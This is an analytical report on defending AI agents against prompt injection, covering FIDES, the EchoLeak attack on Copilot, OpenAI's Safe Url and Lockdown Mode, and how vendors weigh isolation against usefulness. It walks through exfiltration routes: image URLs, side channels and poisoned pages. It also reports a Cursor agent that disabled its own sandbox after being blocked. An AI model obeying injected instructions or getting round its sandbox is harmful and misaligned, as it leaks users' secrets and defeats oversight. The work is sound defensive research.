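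They also chose the labels with the benchmark in mind, marking as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, so no attack in the test could come from a field labelled "trusted". In a real company, somebody has to decide which fields strangers can influence, and a mistake would leave an opening that this test couldn't detect.

Most of the failures on ordinary tasks were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The researchers found that about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

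One task succeeded when it should have failed. The user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which were labelled as trusted, but not the descriptions. It judged a transaction suspicious by its amount alone and changed the password. FIDES did not block this because the decision used only trusted data, but the agent had acted without checking the descriptions, as a person would.

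### From research to a developer framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES, which began as a research project, was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build their own agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). FIDES runs as middleware, code that sits between the agent and its tools. Microsoft's documentation lists the same two integrity labels and three confidentiality labels: public, private and one tied to a user's identity.

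According to the announcement, most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a homemade list of permitted actions, and neither is deterministic. But a list that code enforces is deterministic. The one in Copilot's content security policy failed because it included a service that forwarded requests.

Microsoft has also described a prototype of information-flow control for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. In one of its scenarios, a stranger posts a request on a public software project that tricks a coding assistant into publishing information from a private project it can also read. Ordinary permissions can't separate the two projects because the developer has access to both, but information-flow labels can.

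It is unclear whether Microsoft 365 Copilot uses any of this. The July 2025 post mentions FIDES only as research, and Microsoft's documented data-loss prevention rules for Copilot have no condition for untrusted text. This suggests that Copilot doesn't use FIDES, at least not in a form that customers can control. Companies that build their own agents with Agent Framework can therefore have a protection that Microsoft does not document for Copilot.

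### Would FIDES have stopped EchoLeak?

Suppose Microsoft had built Copilot on FIDES, and Dana asks about the company's acquisition plans. The search returns an internal file and the attacker's email. In a setup like the one Costa and colleagues tested, the planner reads the file directly because Dana's own files are trusted, but it receives only a variable name in place of the untrusted email's text.

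If the planner answers from the file alone, the attack fails. If it sends the email to the separate model for a summary, that model may follow the hidden instructions, but it has received only the email, so it has no secrets to put into an image address. FIDES stops EchoLeak in both cases without having to detect that the email is an attack.

Two other cases are less safe. The planner might give the separate model several outside emails at once, including the attacker's email and a customer's confidential message. The attacker's email could then make that model put the customer's message into an image address. Or the planner might open the attacker's email and read it beside the internal file, as Copilot did in 2025. FIDES would mark the resulting answer as untrusted and readable only by Dana, but it might still display it.

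The reason is that Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default and check policies only before tool calls. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image in an answer. Costa and colleagues note that developers can check policies on answers too. If Copilot did so and counted the image's server as a recipient, the rule *R* ⊆ *S* would forbid the image, because the server's owner is not in the set {Dana}.

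FIDES would therefore have stopped the simple version of EchoLeak, and it could have stopped the rest if Microsoft had treated the answer as a sink. Dana would have lost little, because Copilot could still have shown her answers based on outside mail as plain text, without loading images or making links clickable.

Other ordinary requests would suffer more:

- Dana asks the agent to pay an invoice using the details in the supplier's email. The policy on consequential actions blocks the payment, because the account number comes from a stranger.
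- She asks it to send the supplier a delivery date from an internal schedule. The confidentiality policy blocks the message, although telling the supplier is the purpose of the request.
- She asks it to do whatever a customer's email requests, such as changing an order. The planner has to read the email to know what to do, and after that it can't make the change.

In all three cases, FIDES could let the agent prepare the action and leave the last step to Dana. That would be a minor limitation for an assistant like the Copilot of 2025, which mostly answered questions and wrote drafts for users to send, but a much greater one for an agent meant to complete such tasks alone.

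Reddy and Gujral propose a simpler rule, under which Copilot answers from internal sources by default and uses outside material only when the user asks for it. They write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but in their own table of defences they predict that this measure would not stop the zero-click theft, and they ran no experiments that could settle the matter. The rule would have blocked the email in most cases, since few employees would have asked for it. It would also have made Copilot worse at answering questions such as what the company and a supplier have agreed, because half of the answer is in the supplier's messages.

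### Later flaws and a new mail filter

In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another command injection flaw in Copilot that could let an attacker without an account obtain information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a severity of 9.3, the same as Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, along with an official fix and no known exploitation. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers a 2026 flaw that also required no action from customers. "Information disclosure" can refer to an injection or to an ordinary programming error, so counting such advisories would not show how often injections have worked. Outside researchers were still finding ways to extract data from Copilot after EchoLeak, such as the attack through Bing that Okemwa described in 2026.

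Microsoft has warned that "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites can influence an assistant's later answers. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Limits on links and images would not prevent this kind of manipulation, because no data leaves the company.

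Microsoft's guidance *Defend against indirect prompt injection* advises developers to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. But the company's most visible new protection in 2026 was another detector. On 9 July, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its mail security service, would scan incoming email for injections. The feature is on by default for customers with the more expensive licences. Defender handles any message in which it detects an injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before it reaches the mailbox (Office 365 IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026).

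Filtering at this point protects every assistant that reads the mailbox, including those from other companies, and inconveniences users only when Defender quarantines a legitimate message. But Aim's researchers got past Copilot's classifiers with an email that read like ordinary business correspondence, and a similar one might get past Defender and reach Dana's inbox.

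## Limiting what can leave: OpenAI's link checks and Lockdown Mode

In EchoLeak, the stolen data left Copilot inside the address of an image. Johann Rehberger reported the same weakness in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his security blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI now has two protections against it. Safe Url checks web addresses before ChatGPT loads them, and Lockdown Mode turns off most of the features that connect ChatGPT to the outside. Both restrict what can leave but don't stop an injection from reaching the model.

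### Why OpenAI guards the exit

In March 2026 OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, for instance by claiming that a refund never arrived, and the employer can't expect the worker to spot every lie. It therefore caps refunds in software to limit the damage a deceived worker can do. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human would need in the agent's position, and build those.

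OpenAI focuses its safeguards for ChatGPT on the point where data could leave or an action could do harm. Its stated aim is that ChatGPT should not take risky actions or transmit sensitive information "silently or without appropriate safeguards". That aim still allows a risky transmission if the user approves it.

*The Framing Gap* (2026), which studies injections that try to steal a secret from an agent's context, gives a reason not to rely on instructions to the model. A rule against revealing the secret "in any form" cut the attacks' success rate from 31.9% to zero, but 48.8% succeeded when the rule named specific behaviours without that catch-all. A separate detector caught every reworded attack with no false alarms, which is much better than OpenAI expects of such filters, but the researchers had fixed the attacks' wording in advance.

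### What Safe Url checks

A web address can carry private data, as it did in EchoLeak. The browser sends the full address to the site's server, which commonly logs it. The user may not notice, because ChatGPT might make the request in the background to load an image or preview a link.

OpenAI first addressed this in December 2023, when ChatGPT began checking whether an image was "safe" before displaying it, according to Willison's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Rehberger could not tell exactly how OpenAI decided which images were safe, but he found ways around the check. He also found that the ChatGPT apps for Macs and iPhones lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained its rule the following January in a blog post and a longer paper.

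OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not relying on the simplest rule, which would allow only well-known sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at an approved address and end at an attacker's. EchoLeak exploited a similar gap in Copilot's list of approved sites. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people could get used to clicking through warnings without thinking.

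Safe Url therefore checks the exact address. It works roughly as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address, Safe Url looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it automatically.
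4. If it isn't, OpenAI treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning.

The crawler has no access to the conversation, so a URL it has recorded is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If a model adds the user's email address to the end of a news article's URL, the altered URL is almost certainly not in the index, even though the original is.

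ChatGPT warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The warning shows the address and lets the user copy or open the link. It works only if the user reads the address and notices the information in it. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also treats any address the user types as safe for the rest of that chat.

By March 2026 the same mechanism covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer research tasks, and page visits and bookmarks in Atlas. Small applications that ChatGPT builds for the user run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communication and ask for consent.

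### What the check leaves open

The one guarantee OpenAI claims for Safe Url is that it prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. This covers only quiet leaks, since a user who clicks through the warning can still send the data. OpenAI doesn't promise that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions, or that a site won't try to trick the user.

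Even addresses in the index can leak a little information. An attacker with two public pages can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about the conversation from which page ChatGPT loads, although neither address contains private data. Rehberger says that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this kind of leak, which resembles the side channels in CaMeL. He suggests storing responses for a few minutes, or stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure would reduce the leak but not eliminate it.

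Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check, so a new feature could ship without it. He still considers Safe Url a significant improvement.

Safe Url probably raises some false alarms too. A harmless link may be missing from the index because the page was published an hour ago, or because a site created the link for one customer's booking. OpenAI doesn't say how often users see the warning, so it is hard to judge whether Safe Url avoids the fatigue that OpenAI feared a strict list would cause.

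### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, as an optional setting for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It was first available on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own accounts.

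The table gives the restrictions in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page that the company revised in October 2026.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not retrieve or display them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editor | The user cannot give it network access |
| Downloading files for data analysis | Off, but ChatGPT can still use files the user uploads |
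| Memory, file uploads, image generation and sharing of conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Cached pages are copies that OpenAI already holds, so ChatGPT can read them without sending a live request outside OpenAI's network. This prevents an injection from using browsing to pass data to an attacker. The copies may be out of date, and some pages may be missing. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, and says it disables some features entirely because it can't offer strong deterministic guarantees for them.

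Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which exposes whatever that chat contains. ChatGPT's memory still carries details from one chat to another, so a detail from a protected chat could presumably turn up in an unprotected one unless the user also turns off memory.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the mode a "pragmatic concession" that is worthwhile for anyone handling sensitive data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls it a band-aid. OpenAI's description is compatible with both views, since the company says an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answer. It also warns that data could still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

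### Connected apps, and changes since June

Connected apps are the most obvious remaining way for data to leave, and an organisation's administrators control much of it. They assign employees to a Lockdown Mode role and choose which apps, and which actions within each app, those employees can use. The mode doesn't automatically disable every app, because some organisations depend on them.

OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps, even for reading. With a trusted app, reading is less risky than writing because it changes nothing that an outsider could see, but it can bring in secrets that then leak through another route. The risk of writing depends on who can see the result, and OpenAI recommends against any write action whose result an attacker might be able to see.

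In June, synced connectors, which copy a company's files to OpenAI in advance, were a middle option. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that they carried a lower risk because searching the copy triggered no live request. On 16 October, OpenAI retired administrator-managed synced connectors and directed customers to live apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

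The help page still mentions indexed sources, though their availability depends on the workspace. But many companies now seem to have to choose between giving Lockdown Mode users a live connection to their files and giving them no connection. OpenAI has added controls over what some live apps can retrieve, including one that excludes emails by sensitivity label. These controls limit what a prompt injection could steal, much as Microsoft's labels do for Copilot.

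The rules for personal accounts have become less specific. In June the mode allowed synced connectors and blocked live access and write actions. The later help page says the mode blocks them "when those actions conflict with its security protections". It doesn't say which actions conflict, so users can't tell from it exactly what an app may still do.

OpenAI also changed how it describes prompt injection. The Decoder quotes the June version of the help page as saying that the threat "is not currently a major risk". The later version calls it a known security risk.

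OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to Lockdown Mode between late September and the end of October 2026, but ChatGPT gained new connections in that time. On 2 October OpenAI began offering Finances, which connects to a user's financial accounts, to free users in the US. Lockdown Mode disables Finances. OpenAI had also just introduced "dots", agents with their own cloud computers that keep working in connected apps between conversations. The list of features that Lockdown Mode restricts doesn't mention dots, so it is unclear whether the mode affects them. Because Lockdown Mode works by disabling named features, OpenAI has to update it whenever it adds a new feature that can send data out.

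### Elevated Risk labels

In February OpenAI also began labeling a few existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex that use the network as "Elevated Risk". The label means that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the feature's risks, most commonly prompt injection. In Codex it appears on the screen where a developer grants network access, along with an explanation of the risks and when access is appropriate.

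The label doesn't limit what a feature can do. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers labeled features as optional early access, outside the warranties that cover its generally available services. A customer who turns one on therefore seems to accept some of the legal risk as well as the security risk.

OpenAI wrote in February that it would remove a label once it determined that advances in security had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The help page says only that it "may" do so. OpenAI makes this judgement itself and has not specified a test that a feature must pass or a maximum attack success rate. Unless OpenAI publishes its evidence when it removes a label, customers won't know whether the feature has become safer or the company has become more willing to accept the risk.

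### One poisoned page in three settings

Suppose Lena, an operations manager, tells ChatGPT that her company will close its Leeds office in March, which the staff there don't yet know. She asks it to compare removal firms. One review page has hidden instructions for AI assistants to recommend a particular firm and to load an image whose address includes the location and date of the move. Assume the model's training fails to prevent this and it follows both instructions.

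If ChatGPT doesn't check addresses, as in early 2023, it loads the image and the attacker reads the location and date in the server's log. Lena sees a comparison of removal firms and perhaps a broken image.

With Safe Url, the address is not in the index, because the model has just built it from the conversation. ChatGPT prompts the agent to look elsewhere or shows Lena the warning. She has a good chance of noticing "Leeds" and "March" in the address but could miss a less obvious detail. An attacker with suitable public pages might still learn a simpler fact, such as whether the office is closing at all.

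In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read the review page only if OpenAI has a cached copy. It doesn't contact the attacker's server to read the page, and it can't load the image from there. This should also prevent the smaller leak, since the attacker can't see which cached pages ChatGPT reads.

None of these settings protects ChatGPT's recommendation from the attacker's instructions, which may also be in the cached copy, so Lena may end up hiring the attacker's firm. She could reduce that risk by checking reviews on another site, but ChatGPT gives her no particular reason to.

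The closing date could also leave through an app. Suppose Lena's administrator has allowed ChatGPT to write to the company's project tracker, which some outside contractors can read. An injected instruction could make ChatGPT add the date to a task there. This needs no unusual web address, and Lockdown Mode permits it because the administrator has enabled the action. The administrator could prevent it by giving ChatGPT read-only access to the tracker, but Lena would then have to enter her own updates.

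### How close this comes to information-flow control

Safe Url resembles information-flow control because it tests whether an address could contain something from the conversation. FIDES would do this with labels, marking any address the model built from a secret as secret too. Safe Url has no labels and instead relies on the index, in effect treating every address in it as public and every other address as possibly secret. Google's outbound link rules for Gemini serve the same purpose.

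This method is simpler than tracking every piece of data, and nobody has to label the user's files. But it can't distinguish an address containing the Leeds closing date from one containing a harmless search term. Its guarantee also covers only addresses, so if an agent types the date into a form on a well-known page, the date can reach the form's owner even though the page's address is in the index. FIDES would check the text as well as the destination. Its integrity labels could also stop the agent from booking a firm on the recommendation of a stranger's page.

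Lockdown Mode closes the same exits whether a chat contains a company secret or a recipe. It doesn't track information, so a wrong label can't make it fail. A system with labels could leave live browsing on until private information enters the chat, then turn it off. With Lockdown Mode, Lena has to decide which chats need protection, possibly before she knows what they will contain.

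## What the vendors' choices show about the cost in usefulness

OpenAI could have spared Lena that decision by turning Lockdown Mode on for everyone, but it chose not to. Other vendors also left strong protections off by default or out of their products. The table lists what the main products isolated in late 2026 or, for Atlas, before OpenAI closed it in August. The last column refers to the limits in the same row.

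| Product | Machine isolated | Information isolated | Exits limited by code | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Runs on OpenAI's servers | None found | Partly, by Safe Url | Yes |
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | Runs on OpenAI's servers | None found | Yes, except through enabled apps | No |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Yes | None found | Unclear | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | None found | Partly, by Safe Url | Yes, but logged-out mode was optional |
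| Gemini's cloud agent | Yes | None found | Yes, by outbound link rules | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Partly: the critic does not read web pages, but the planner does | Partly: code checks addresses that the model writes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | No | None found | None found | Nothing to turn on |
| Perplexity Comet | No | None found | None found | Nothing to turn on |
| Brave's agent | Partly: a separate profile on the user's computer | Partly: a second model checks actions without the raw page | Partly: Brave blocks four kinds of page | Yes, once the user enables the agent |
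| Claude Code, local | Yes, for shell commands | Partly: auto mode's classifier does not receive what Claude reads | Yes, for shell commands | Sandbox no, auto mode yes on most paid plans |
| Codex, local | Yes, for commands | None found | Yes, for commands | Yes |
| Cursor, local | Yes, for commands | None found | Partly: nearly a hundred domains are open | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | Yes | None found | Partly, by a firewall | Yes |
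| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Runs on Microsoft's servers | Partly: labels for secrecy but not for trust | Partly: Microsoft blocks known routes | Blocks yes, data-loss prevention rules no |

No product gets a full "yes" for information, which would require either a quarantine design or labels that record whether text came from a stranger. "None found" means that the vendor's documentation and outside tests describe neither, although a closed product may do more than its vendor publishes.

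### From what vendors shipped to what they expected

One explanation is that vendors expected isolation to make their products much less useful. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Vendors knew about stronger designs.
2. They shipped those designs in part, as options, or not at all.
3. No other reason explains this as well as an expected loss of usefulness.
4. Therefore, vendors judged that loss too high.

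Google and Microsoft certainly knew about isolation, because their own researchers built CaMeL and FIDES, and Parker names CaMeL as an inspiration for Chrome's critic. OpenAI's March 2026 post recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do but mentions neither system. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection, but that is weaker evidence of what it knew about isolation.

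When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, CaMeL did not exist, and the dual-LLM pattern was only a proposal on a blog. Researchers did not adapt CaMeL to agents that click on screens until 2026. The teams that built the earliest browser agents therefore could not have copied the stronger design, which was still only an idea.

The table supports the claim that vendors held back on isolation, as do two product decisions. Google released only part of Origin Sets at first, and Microsoft offered FIDES to developers without documenting any use of it in Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI also relaxed a limit within about a month of launch, when it added logins to its cloud browser.

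Several vendors have mentioned usefulness when explaining such choices. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in June 2026 that Lockdown Mode "has some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In its announcement, OpenAI called the mode "not necessary for most users" and suggested it for times when people will accept less functionality. Parker wrote that Google would tune Chrome's limits to reduce "unnecessary friction", and that agents by nature must work across websites, for example to collect ingredients on one site and fill a shopping cart on another.

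These remarks concern limits on exits and websites. Parker doesn't explain why Google let Chrome's planner keep reading web pages, and OpenAI doesn't discuss separating the planner from untrusted text in its February and March posts. The evidence therefore supports the argument well for Lockdown Mode and Origin Sets, but the argument about quarantine is mostly inference.

"Not necessary for most users" could also be a judgement about risk. A vendor that expects one user in a million to lose data this year will reject a protection that removes a feature people use every week, but it might accept the same protection if it expected one in a hundred. So making a protection optional shows only that the vendor thought the loss of usefulness was too high for the danger it expected, and even a small loss could be too high if it thought attacks were rare. OpenAI wrote in June, on its help page for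 Lockdown Mode, that prompt injection was not a major risk at the time.

A vendor's estimate can also differ from its customers' because the vendor loses subscribers if a product is inconvenient, while the customer loses data if an attack succeeds. OpenAI says it is important for users to decide for themselves whether to accept these risks. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison calls leaving security decisions to users "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". Many users probably can't judge the danger well enough to make that decision.

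### Other reasons to hold back

Quarantine designs cost more to run, and both CaMeL and SA-CUA used far more tokens than an unprotected agent. If running costs were the main obstacle, vendors would probably sell isolation as an expensive extra, or add it as models became cheaper. But running costs can't explain why Lockdown Mode is optional, since the mode mostly turns features off. Google already pays for some extra computing by running a second model to check actions in Chrome. Engineering effort is harder to rule out as an obstacle. Microsoft took months to repair EchoLeak alone, and rebuilding an assistant around labels would be a much larger job.

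Some tasks can't work under a strict quarantine because the next step depends on what a page or message contains, as in many of AgentDojo's banking tasks. That would explain where the loss of usefulness comes from, so it supports the argument more than it weakens it. If it fully explained the vendors' choices, they would have used quarantine for tasks whose steps don't depend on the content, such as summarising email, but none of the products in the table has a documented quarantine even for those.

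OpenAI has also advised users against requests that quarantine would rule out. In his post about Atlas, Stuckey recommended well-defined actions on trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, over a request like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". Users who follow this advice would lose little if Atlas refused such requests. OpenAI still allowed them, which suggests that it valued the option, or that it didn't expect users to follow the advice.

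Competition probably affected when products shipped. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), updated in January 2025, relays a report that concerns about prompt injection had delayed Operator. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards, and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. OpenAI therefore seems to have been willing to wait for some protection while a competitor's product was already out. By October 2025 it had released a browser agent that could use the user's own logins.

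Atlas also seems to have been rushed. The day after its launch, Willison tried the agent on GitHub and on an online banking site. Watch Mode didn't seem to turn on at either, and the agent kept going after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick trial, and OpenAI had said the agent would pause when the user left the tab, which may not include switching applications.

Google has moved Gemini's agent onto cloud machines with outbound link rules, and Cursor has added a stricter setting for reading files. But nearly two years after Operator launched, no vendor in the table documents a quarantine. If competition were the main reason for leaving out isolation, vendors should have added it once their products were established. Competition can therefore explain a rushed launch better than it can explain the continued lack of a documented quarantine.

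Vendors may also have expected better models to make isolation unnecessary. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI's long-term goal is for people to trust the agent like their most competent and security-aware colleague. That goal depends on the model's judgement, since people generally let a trusted colleague read outside messages. In March 2026 OpenAI predicted that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a human, but added that relying on one isn't always feasible or cost-effective. The previous December, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had admitted that prompt injection made deterministic security guarantees "challenging".

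If vendors believed this, they would loosen restrictions as their models' test results improved. Anthropic has done so with its Chrome extension and with Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI plans to remove its "Elevated Risk" labels when it thinks security has improved enough. But OpenAI also says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Google built its link rules because detectors miss attacks. The vendors seem to expect the risk to shrink to a level they can accept.

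The most likely explanation is that vendors expect attacks to succeed less often every year, and so don't think a restriction that permanently breaks some tasks is worthwhile. A vendor could show how much this expectation and the loss of usefulness each mattered by testing its own product with and without a quarantine and publishing the task completion, running costs and successful attacks. The research papers report similar tests, but on benchmark agents rather than shipped products.

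Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that the differences between browsers come partly from their architecture. The most restrictive browsers put limited information about a page into a fixed prompt, while most of the least restrictive use a full agent that operates the browser as a person would. A vendor that starts with a full agent has to remove abilities to make it safer, and customers notice a lost ability more than one the product never had.

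### Why coding agents are different

Coding agents support the argument that vendors decide mainly by usefulness. Their vendors shipped firm isolation where it made the product more convenient, and advertised it as a convenience. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The coding products also fit the explanation based on engineering effort, since macOS and Linux already contained most of the necessary parts.

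The sandbox was convenient because it removed prompts that coding agents already showed. A browser agent may not show any. According to Staufer and colleagues, Comet asks for no approval once the user has given it a task, and offers no way to step in while it works. Such an agent has no prompts for isolation to remove, and isolating it would add some or require extra logins. SOPGuard barely changed task success in its own tests, but it relies on asking the user when data crosses from one site to another.

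The two kinds of agent also need access to different things. A coding agent can usually run a project's tests without the keys to the company's servers, so a sandbox can block access to the keys without preventing the task. An agent that pays an electricity bill can't do so if a boundary blocks its access to the electricity account. An operating system can also check which files a program opens much more easily than it can determine what a click will do.

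Even coding vendors left ways out of the sandbox for commands that don't work inside it. Help Net Security describes a case in Cursor, which Forever Security found while researching the browsers built into coding tools. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved the command with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked it, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. Forever says the attack doesn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. Gal Weizman of Forever said he had also seen agents get around their own safeguards in other research. A sandbox without exceptions would have kept the command blocked, but developers would have had to run incompatible commands themselves.

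Anthropic's defaults are harder to reconcile with the argument. The company found that its sandbox greatly reduced prompts, yet it left the sandbox off by default and turned on a classifier instead. It may have done so because some common tools fail inside the sandbox, which would also be a judgement about usefulness, but it hasn't explained the choice.

### What customers did

Vendors might also have left isolation out because few customers asked for it. There is little public evidence on this, and much of it is about whether people want agents at all.

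Some businesses evidently consider the current products too risky. In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers until they can manage the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Its analysts wrote that "default AI browser settings prioritize user experience over security", which is close to the conclusion above. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes stronger wording from the same report, that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Besides prompt injection, Gartner was concerned that agents might buy the wrong things with company money and that employees might have an agent complete their security training.

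PYMNTS reports that 98% of business leaders in its research were unwilling to let AI agents take actions in core systems, mainly for lack of trust. Yet Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. A company can experiment with agents while keeping them out of its core systems, in which case the customer provides the isolation. Neither source shows that these companies would buy a more isolated product if it did less.

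Far fewer consumers used ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's early browser agent, than the company wanted. According to The Information, OpenAI's target was 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 68 million people at the time. The agent peaked at about four million paying users around its launch in July 2025 and fell below one million a few months later.

ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser, but the reasons for its reported decline in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* aren't specific to that form of isolation. People didn't know what to use the agent for or didn't know it existed, and it had problems with speed, reliability and cybersecurity. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, a 2025 study of 31 people who tried Operator and a rival agent called Manus, found similar confusion. Many participants were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to give them, and what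 their own role was while the agent worked. They were still generous about the results, even when tasks failed, though none had used an agent before and the novelty may have made them more generous.

An agent in the user's own browser didn't clearly do better. Willison tried Atlas and compared its agent to a first-time computer user painstakingly learning to use a mouse. He had yet to find a use for it. OpenAI closed Atlas after less than a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to an effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic. James Sun of OpenAI said the replacement drew on lessons from Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

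OpenAI listed multiple tabs, downloads, better navigation and support for logging in to accounts as improvements in the replacement. All four let the agent do more, and two also widen what a hijacked agent could reach. OpenAI's product team apparently concluded from Atlas that users wanted a more capable agent, although OpenAI did not publish the feedback behind this.

The number of people who choose a safer setting would be some evidence of how much usefulness it takes away. OpenAI gave no such number for Lockdown Mode in its February announcement or in the June update that extended the mode to personal accounts, and Stuckey's post about Atlas doesn't say how many people used logged-out mode. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because people rarely change default settings. If 2% of users turned on Lockdown Mode, the other 98% might include many who had never heard of it.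 A trial that turned the mode on for a random group of users, and recorded how many turned it off and why, would measure the loss of usefulness much better.

For coding agents, the nearest equivalent is Cursor's report that a third of requests ran in its sandbox, though that figure counts requests rather than people.

Codex at least shows that a sandbox on by default doesn't keep people away. The Next Web (2026), citing OpenAI executives, reports that Codex had five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and roughly eight million by mid-July, but warns that the company's usage figures are unaudited. More than a million people used it for work other than software development. Most of the sudden growth in July came after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, so the sandbox probably had little to do with it. An unknown number of Codex users had also turned the sandbox off.
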